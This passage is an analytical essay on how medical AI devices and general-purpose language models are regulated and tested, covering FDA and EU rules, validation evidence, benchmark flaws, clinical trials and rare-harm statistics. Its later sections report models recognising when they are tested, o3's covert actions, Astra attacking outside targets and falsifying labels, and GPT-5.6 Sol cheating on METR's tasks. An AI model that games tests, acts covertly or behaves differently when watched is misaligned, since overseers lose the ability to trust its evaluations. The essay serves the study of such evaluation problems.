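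In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should review generative AI devices. Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency's paper is a set of 26 questions and not yet guidance. One idea is to assess these devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, with standard tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A pilot programme already lets some companies collect data from real patients without first getting the usual authorisation. One of these companies offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice.

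### Software that escapes device review

Many AI tools never go through FDA review. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with ordinary medical information, and its advice must go to a health professional. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for the advice, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

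The FDA published new guidance on this exemption on 6 January 2026. Its 2022 version generally treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device. Under the new version, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that Harvard researcher Bill Lotter identified two uses on which the FDA had reversed its position. A network that reads mammograms still needs review because it analyses images, but a language model that works from a radiologist's written findings may not.

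The exemption reverses London's argument by letting an explanation replace testing. A language model can easily generate plausible reasons for its advice, even if those reasons played no part in producing it. That may not matter if the doctor checks each reason against the patient's record and a published guideline. But a doctor in a hurry may not check, and nobody has to measure how often the advice is wrong.

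Other tools fall outside FDA review in practice or because of how companies market them. Hospitals adopted the first Epic sepsis model without FDA clearance. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that gives wellness advice and said the feature needed no FDA submission. The FDA doesn't currently regulate commercial chatbots either, although people ask them health questions.

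### How often "validated" is true

In a 2021 study in *Nature Medicine*, Eric Wu and colleagues used public documents to check the evidence behind 130 medical AI devices that the FDA had authorised. For 126 devices, the makers reported only retrospective tests, which use data collected before the study. None of the 54 devices that the researchers classed as high-risk had a prospective test. The reports for 93 devices included no evidence of testing at more than one site.

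In 2024, Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues looked at 521 device authorisations. They counted a device as clinically validated if anyone, including its maker, had published a test of it on real patient data. They found no such test for 226 (43%). The table combines their figures with those of Wu and colleagues and with the search for outcome studies that HealthDay described.

| Meaning of "validated" | Devices with public evidence | Share |
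|---|---|---|
| Tested on real patient data | 295 of 521 | 57% |
| Tested at more than one site | 37 of 130 | 28% |
| Tested prospectively | 148 of 521 | 28% |
| Tested in a randomised trial | 22 of 521 | 4% |
| Tested for effects on outcomes such as death | At most 3 of 1,357 | 0.2% |

Companies may have given the FDA evidence that they didn't publish, so the true shares could be higher. Some devices, such as a program that measures the size of an organ on a scan, also need little testing on patients. But doctors can cite only the evidence available to them. If "validated" means having a published test on patient data, somewhat more than half of these authorised devices qualify. London's conditions require a prospective comparison with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients, and very few devices meet them. The figures also leave out software that doesn't go through review, which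 may have no public evidence.

AI devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled in a 2025 study of 950 devices by Branden Lee and colleagues in *JAMA Health Forum*. Sixty of the devices had been through a total of 182 recalls, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation. A recall can be a correction, such as a software update, that leaves the device on sale. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. The study doesn't prove that better testing would have prevented the problems. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, so differences between companies may also matter.

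Of these AI devices, 6% had a recall, and 32% of the drugs that Downing and colleagues followed had a safety problem. These rates can't be compared directly, because the researchers counted different events and many of the devices had been on sale for only a few years. Harm from AI is also harder to notice. If a patient develops liver damage, her doctor may suspect a new drug, but a cancer that a model missed looks like any other missed cancer when it appears a year later. Kellie Owens, who teaches medical ethics at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are looser than they should be. She thinks sellers should make sure their products keep working, and says they don't always do so.

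### Models that hospitals build themselves

Large teaching hospitals also build models for their own patients. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, proposed in 2026 that Congress create a separate framework for these models. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he thinks the government should neither regulate them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts told RAPS they support the plan.

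There is a good case for regulating hospital-built models differently from purchased ones. A hospital that builds a model from its own records avoids much of the distribution shift that a purchased model faces, and its staff can check the results on their own patients. Requiring full device review for every update could discourage this work. But the hospital would be judging its own product, using records that reflect its own practices. The asthma rule came from such records, and a local test might have missed it. A separate framework would therefore need outside reviewers who can ask how the hospital treated the patients in the data. It should also cover a model only at the hospital that built it, because the advantage of local data is lost when another hospital adopts the model.

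### The European timetable

European Union law already regulates medical devices, including software. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Makers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their training data, arrange for human oversight and tell users how accurate the system is. They must also make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it properly, which probably doesn't require explaining every step of a neural network's calculation.

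These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to The National Law Review, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses. The European Commission had also proposed in December 2025 to leave most of the requirements for medical devices to device law.

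The separate list includes systems for emergency triage and for deciding who is eligible for public healthcare. When a significant decision is based on one of these systems, the Act gives the people affected a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A patient whose scan an AI device has read doesn't get the same right under the Act. European law relies more on testing and oversight for AI that helps to make a diagnosis.

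## Testing a general-purpose model that has no single use

Regulators judge drugs and medical devices against a stated use, and a drug trial tests one product for one use. In a lithium trial, for example, researchers give people with bipolar disorder one lithium salt, in doses that keep the blood level within a set range, and count relapses. A general-purpose language model has no single use to test, and the task, the users, the instructions and the model itself can all change after the test.

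### What a drug trial keeps fixed

When a model has no fixed task, its overall accuracy depends on what people ask it, just as a mammogram model's accuracy depends on the mix of tumours. Suppose a model is right on 95% of questions about drug doses and 60% of questions about whether a symptom is urgent. If four in five questions are about doses, its overall accuracy is 88%. If four in five are about symptoms, it is 67%. A hospital can count how many of its patients have large tumours, but nobody knows what tasks people will give a chatbot next year. Nobody has measured the chatbot's accuracy on most of those tasks either.

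The population isn't fixed because anyone can use the model. A specialist might paste in a page of a child's laboratory results, while the child's parent might type one sentence about the child. These two users give the model different information to work with, whereas a pill contains the same dose whoever takes it.

Instructions and surrounding software also change what a model does. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, in which a language model checks clinicians' notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed it. In early testing, the model raised too many red alerts about gaps in patients' histories. Penda reduced them mainly by rewriting the prompt, the written instructions sent to the model with each case. An earlier version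 of the tool worked only when clinicians clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. A test of the model alone would not have shown the effects of rewriting the prompt or of no longer requiring a click.

A company can update a model so much that it is effectively a new product, yet keep the same name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update within days because the model had started flattering users and endorsing their impulses. OpenAI said its usual tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. A drug company that changed a molecule this much would have a new drug and would need new trials.

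### How a benchmark produces an accuracy figure

Developers usually report a model's abilities as scores on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A program gives the model each question, compares its answer with the correct one, and calculates the share of answers that are right. This score measures performance on those questions, and it is evidence of a broader ability, such as medical reasoning, only if the questions represent that ability well. Psychologists call this property construct validity.

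For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They asked what ability each benchmark was meant to measure, what task it used to measure that ability, and how answers were scored. In the well-known benchmark GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the correct one.

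About a fifth of the benchmarks did not define the ability they claimed to measure. Among those that did, nearly half used a contested definition, as is common for terms such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from readily available sources, which can make a test unrepresentative in ways that are easy to overlook. The review gives the example of a mathematics exam that uses easy numbers because students sit it without calculators. A model's high score on those questions doesn't show that it can handle larger numbers. When two experts assessed the same benchmark, they agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

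Only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. If a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, it scores 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 86%. This interval is valid only if the questions are a random sample of the task. If a benchmark's creators used whatever questions they could find, the interval is a poor guide to how the model would do on others.

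Benchmark questions often come from medical exams, and changing them slightly can show what a score depends on. In 2025 Suhana Bedi and colleagues took multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A model that could work out the original answer and notice it was missing should still have chosen correctly. All the models they tested scored lower on the altered questions, though models designed to reason at length lost less. This suggests the models relied partly on recognising familiar answers. But rejecting every listed option may be harder in itself, for people as well as models, so the drop doesn't measure how much of the original score came from recognition.

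### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The most detailed public account of a failing benchmark comes from software engineering. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source programs. The model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this benchmark, which it had helped create.

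Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never gave, and others checked for repairs it didn't mention. That is about 82 faulty problems out of the benchmark's 500, so a programmer who wrote good code but couldn't guess the hidden requirements might score no more than about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

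OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce the official solution, or exact details of the description, for some problems, so the models must have seen those problems in training. One of the models, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Faulty tests therefore lowered scores while leaked answers raised them, and a total score doesn't show how large each effect was. The builders of a mammogram model can set aside test images before training starts, but developers of language models train on so much public text that they may not know which tests it includes.

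Because the audit covered only problems that a model often failed, it was likely to find tests that were too strict and to miss tests so lenient that they accept bad code. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the original benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch also reports there that it significantly upgraded its scaffold (the software through which a model works on each task) in February 2026. A change in scores around that date could reflect the scaffold instead of the model.

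### When people use the model

Even a sound benchmark usually tests a model without a user. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants imagined being the patient in scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

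When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly worse than the comparison group, and were no better than that group at choosing what to do.

The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. First, GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the full scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Many participants left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. Second, even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often didn't include it in their answer. Choosing among the suggestions was difficult because the models offered about two conditions per conversation, and only a third of them were correct. The models were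 also inconsistent. When two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which participants using them scored below 20% in the trial. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in about 61% of cases, and it did poorly on different scenarios than people did. The participants weren't ill, and the models date from 2024. A newer model might ask better questions, but only another trial with people could show whether that helps.

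Doctors know which symptoms matter, so they might get more out of a model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Graders scored their reasoning as well as their final diagnoses. The table compares the results with those of the British trial.

| Task | Model alone | People with the model | People without it |
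|---|---|---|---|
| Public: naming a relevant condition | 95% | Under 35% | A little under half |
| Public: choosing what to do | 56% | Under 45% | No significant difference |
| Physicians: diagnostic reasoning score | 92% | 76% | 74% |

The 95% interval for the physicians' two-point gain runs from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The cases had never been published, so the model can't have memorised them. But the researchers had refined the prompt they used to test the model alone, and physicians had already picked out the relevant facts from each patient's history. Goh and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that the model should diagnose patients without a doctor.

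Other experiments with the same model had better results. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians answered questions about managing patients, such as which tests to order. Those with GPT-4 scored more than six points higher. *From Tool to Teammate* followed up the disappointing diagnostic trial with a customised GPT-4 that showed where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who used it did better than those with conventional resources. A trial of GPT-4 therefore tests a particular task and way of working, so its result may not apply to a hospital that simply gives its doctors a chatbot.

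### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

All of these experiments used written cases. Korom and colleagues, a team from Penda and OpenAI, studied real patients at Penda's clinics, where most patients see clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. The team compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when officers had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

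Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a larger test of patients' health, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the study one of the first randomised trials of generative AI to measure patients' outcomes.

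Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group, but the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the other. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the odds of failure (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool may have had no effect. Their best estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group, more than twice as many as this one had. It would need even more if, like this trial, it randomised officers instead of patients.

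The officers' notes did improve, in that reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when officers had the tool. As with the heart drugs that suppressed extra beats, improving an intermediate measure did not establish that patients benefited. One reason may be that officers often disregarded good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed the advice fully in only about 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The experts considered the officer's response justified in 28% of cases.

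The endpoint may also have missed some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer credits the tool with helping her catch a baby's heart defect. Finding such a defect early could prevent harm months later, which a 14-day trial would not measure. This is only one case, and it would take a longer trial to show how often this happens. The researchers found no serious harm caused by the tool.

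### A biology trial with an uncertain and ageing result

Developers also need to know whether a general-purpose model helps people do harmful things, such as making dangerous viruses without training. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the virus risk indirectly. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that use similar skills but involve a harmless virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models.

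Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio between these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

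Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. People who had them generally got further through the tasks. The researchers also pooled the results in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that a typical task was 1.4 times as likely to succeed with a language model, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The main result rests on nine successes, which are too few to prove that language models don't help novices.

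The models also changed during the trial, as participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 when these were released. Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026. Five days later, OpenAI published its coding audit, which had tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, none of which had been available to the participants. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst the newest models could do.

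Delays like this are normal in research on language models, as the table shows.

| Trial | Models | Data collection ended | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' diagnoses | GPT-4 | December 2023 | October 2024 | 10 months |
| Advice for the public | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | October 2024 | February 2026 | 16 months |
| Novices in a laboratory | Leading models of mid-2025 | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months |
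| Clinics in Kenya | GPT-4o | July 2025 | June 2026 | 11 months |

A drug trial can take much longer than an AI trial and still be useful, because doctors will prescribe the same molecule when it ends. We can still learn about people from older AI trials, since patients will probably keep leaving out symptoms whichever model they use. But the size of the effect applies only to the models that the researchers tested.

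### Certifying one use at a time

Supporters of London's position can reply that nobody needs to test a language model in general, because London would limit each system to the tasks on which researchers have validated it. A regulator could certify one use at a time and require a new test after each update. The Kenyan trial shows that this is possible, since it tested a general-purpose model in a defined job, with particular users and a measured outcome. The job was also fairly broad, with patients whose conditions ranged from skin complaints to fevers. Researchers could study these patients together because treatment failure matters for all of them, so certification would not require a separate trial for every disease.

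A certificate for AI Consult would have to specify the model version, the prompt, the software that triggers alerts, the clinicians who may use it, the kind of clinic and the benefit. On the present evidence, a regulator could certify that the tool improves clinical notes without evident harm, but not that it prevents treatment failures. A clinic might still reasonably buy it, since the language model cost about four US cents per patient.

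Updates would be the main practical difficulty. Penda designed AI Consult so that it could easily replace GPT-4o with another model. Under this scheme, each replacement would suspend the certificate until someone had tested the new combination. If a hospital used language models for ten certified tasks and the developer released three versions a year, it would need 30 retests a year. They couldn't all be full trials. The Kenyan researchers took 12 weeks just to enrol their patients, and their results appeared almost a year later.

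A cheaper retest would run the old and new versions on the same recorded visits and compare their advice. If clinicians respond to the same advice in the same way, this sets a limit on how much the outcome can change:

largest possible change in the failure rate = share of visits in which the advice differs

If the versions agree in 98% of visits, the failure rate can't change by more than 2 percentage points. But the rate was only about 2% in the Kenyan trial, so a change of that size could double it. Experts would therefore have to review the visits in which the advice differed, and a regulator could require a new trial if many of the differences were important. This seems a workable compromise for small updates, but it would work less well for a new model that words its advice more persuasively, because clinicians might respond differently to the same recommendation.

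A hospital could avoid retesting by keeping the old version for as long as the developer supplies it, but its patients would then miss any improvements. Certification could also favour weaker products. TechTarget reports a study in which three general-purpose models outperformed two specialised clinical tools on several medical benchmarks. If only the specialised tools were certified, London's own objection to giving up accuracy might count against the rule. However, the trials with users show that benchmark scores can reveal little about results in practice.

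The larger gap is that certification covers only uses that someone seeks to certify. A company selling a tool to hospitals has a reason to pay for a trial. Nobody has the same reason to test what happens when a patient asks a free chatbot whether to stop taking her pills. Yet Bean and colleagues cite a survey in which one in six American adults consulted chatbots about health at least once a month. Doctors also prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, but the patient still needs a doctor's prescription. She can use a chatbot without anyone's permission, and so can a clinical officer whose certified tool runs on the same model.

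The developer could block some uncertified uses, for instance by having the model decline to recommend doses. But the developer would have to recognise these requests among millions of others, and blocking them would also turn away people who have no doctor to ask. Certificates would do even less to prevent deliberate misuse, because somebody trying to make a dangerous virus would not look for a certified product. For these uses, society depends on tests of the model itself before release. Those tests are informative only if the model behaves the same way in use as in testing.

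## Models that react to being tested, and harms too rare to see in a trial

Tests can miss a rare harm even if a model behaves the same way in testing and in use. Drug trials have the same limitation, and statisticians can calculate how much harm a trial that found none could have missed.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a drug seriously harms a share p of the patients who take it, and each patient's outcome is independent of the others'. The chance that a trial of n patients has no cases of harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the highest rate that a clean trial leaves open is the one that makes this chance 5%:

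(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which doctors call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when some were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, after keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above about 5%, but cannot rule out a rate of 3%.

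By this rule, if none of the 3,000 patients in a drug's trials suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a million people taking the drug would suffer about 1,000 cases. Many drugs reach the market after being tested on fewer people. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline on drugs for long-term conditions that aren't life-threatening, puts the usual total at about 1,500 people, including 300 to 600 treated for six months and 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious side effect, the true rate over a year could still be as high as 3%.

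Before approving a drug, regulators don't expect the company to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. They rely on later reports to find these harms. But they ask for larger or longer studies if animal tests or chemically related drugs suggest a particular danger. Partial knowledge of a drug therefore helps them recognise when the usual number of patients is too small.

Rare harms are a much bigger problem for a popular language model. Suppose a model has 1.2 billion weekly users, and each makes one request a week that could lead to a certain kind of harm. If the harm follows one such request in ten million, it will happen about 120 times a week. A developer who tested 3,000 such requests would have a 0.03% chance of seeing the harm even once. That rate would hardly matter if the harm were a rude reply, but it would matter if the harm were someone following advice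 to take a fatal dose.

Ruling out a harm rate above one in ten million would take 30 million tests with no harmful answers. Software can run that many, but someone has to judge the answers, probably with another model that also makes mistakes. The tests must also be independent and representative of real requests. A developer may learn little more from a thousand rewordings of one question than from the original.

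### Forecasting behaviour that no test has produced

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get more information from each test than a single refusal provides. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. The researchers therefore estimated the probability that each request would get a harmful answer, then looked at how the highest of these probabilities increased with the number of requests.

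They found that if p is the chance that the riskiest of n requests gets a harmful answer, −ln(−ln p) rises roughly in a straight line with ln n, so they could extend the line beyond their sample. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 gets a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so 1% of the time. Extending the line gives about 5% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000. The developer would have reason to expect harmful answers at that scale, even though almost every test so far had ended in a refusal.

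The team tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all sample sizes, about a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, though these answers may not match what the model does.

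A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is much better than knowing only that nothing has gone wrong yet. The larger difficulty is that real use can differ greatly from testing. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion users means a factor of a million. Each forecast relies on the ten riskiest requests in the sample, so an unusual sample can skew it. The forecasts also assume that real requests resemble the test requests, but people who want to misuse a model will change their approach until something works.

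Other researchers look for realistic examples of a rare behaviour instead of estimating its rate. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for doing this and finds that no training method from earlier work beat a simple baseline. In the baseline, researchers sample from the model until it shows the behaviour, then train a copy on those examples. The baseline is little help with the rarest behaviours, because researchers lack examples to train on.

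### Telling a test from real use

All of these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. A lithium tablet does not change when a patient enrols in a trial, though the patient may know she is in one. But Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. This came to light after researchers measured exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers programmed the software to do this, but a language model could learn to respond differently to tests without anyone intending it, because its training data include descriptions of tests and its training rewards good results on them.

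Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested rather than in real use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test from mentioning it and from acting on it. The evidence is strongest for recognition. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model had an area under the curve of 0.83, well above chance. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

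Researchers have also looked inside models for signs that they distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the numbers passing through a network. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate the two kinds of prompt in all six models studied, with an area under the curve above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the information is there, but not that it affects the answer. A probe might also pick up a difference in format, since test questions often look alike.

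Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can count how often that reasoning mentions being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes an early case from 2024, when Claude 3 Opus reasoned unprompted about being tested during an information retrieval task. Such remarks are now common in some safety tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found them in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%.

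A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% of interactions with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6. A developer who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling.

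The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, similarly warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

The best evidence that awareness of being tested can change a model's behavior comes from experiments that alter that awareness. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo trained the model o3 not to act covertly against its instructions. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test runs, but the model's reasoning also mentioned being tested more often. When the researchers varied how much the reasoning mentioned it, they found that the more it did, the rarer covert actions became. They could not rule out that awareness had caused part of the improvement.

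Results from other experiments are less consistent. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an experiment in which changing the internal signal for awareness of being tested made some models safer and others less safe. In another, adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that a safety claim based on benchmarks can mislead unless it specifies which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

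Simple comparisons are harder to interpret. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning mentioned a test, and in 39% of those where it didn't. Awareness of a test may have made the model more careful, or an obvious hazard may have made a task both look more like a test and easier to handle safely. In one case, the model's reasoning described the task as a simulated test in which refusing might be correct, but the model still carried out the unsafe instruction.

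Awareness of being tested could even make a model behave worse. AISI gave Astra difficult security tasks in a simulated environment. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, the test exaggerates the danger. But OpenAI notes that other companies' models had attacked real systems after their reasoning wrongly described parts of the environment as simulated.

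Researchers have shown that models often recognise tests and that this can change how some of them behave. But it is usually an inference that a particular model passed a particular test because it recognised it, and will behave worse in use. In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra showed high awareness of being tested and Apollo had three days to test it.

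### How much a clean result is worth

The worst case is easy to calculate. Suppose a model always behaves well when it detects a test, and it detects a share d of them. Only the undetected tests can reveal harm, so the rule of three becomes:

highest rate of harm ≈ 3 / [n × (1 − d)]

| Share of tests the model detects | Tests out of 3,000 that can reveal harm | Highest rate compatible with no harm | Clean tests needed to limit the rate to 0.1% |
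|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% | 6,000 |
| 90% | 300 | 1% | 30,000 |
| 99% | 30 | 10% | 300,000 |

If Astra detected only the tests that its reasoning mentioned, about half, the limit would merely double. The danger is that it may also detect tests without mentioning them, so nobody knows the true value of d. If the model detects 90% of tests, 3,000 clean results limit the rate of harm to 1%, ten times the figure that the developer would otherwise report. Even that assumes the undetected tests are as challenging as the rest. A model may be most likely to recognise the tests that offer the strongest temptation to misbehave, because those look the most contrived.

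Passing a test is strong evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would probably have failed. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a model is safe, and that a safe model always passes. If an unsafe model would fail 80% of the time, a pass raises the developer's confidence to 98%. If an unsafe model would fail only 10% of the time, because it usually detects the test, a pass raises confidence to 91%.

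### Cheating on a test of ability

Models can also distort a test without hiding anything. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person takes, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Sol often exploited faults in the test or used methods the task prohibited. METR detected more of this cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts.

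| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the cheating attempts as failures probably understates Sol's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving those attempts out removes some of the longest and most informative tasks. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend in AI progress to judge that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

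METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something more serious. METR said it might worry more about a future model with a much cleaner record, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. It added that an ordinary evaluation before release can't settle whether a model has done so, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR said it changed no conclusions as a result.

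### More realistic tests

One reply is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use, which is easy for narrow medical AI. In a hospital's silent test, a mammogram model receives the same images it would receive in real use, so nothing in them indicates a test.

Developers of language models can get close to this by taking recorded real conversations, removing the last reply and having the new model write its own. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 showed awareness of being tested much less often in these simulations than in traditional tests, and at a rate far closer to that in real use. Developers can also compare how often a model mentions testing in the two settings, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does. The Claude results suggest treating that comparison with caution, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning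 it.

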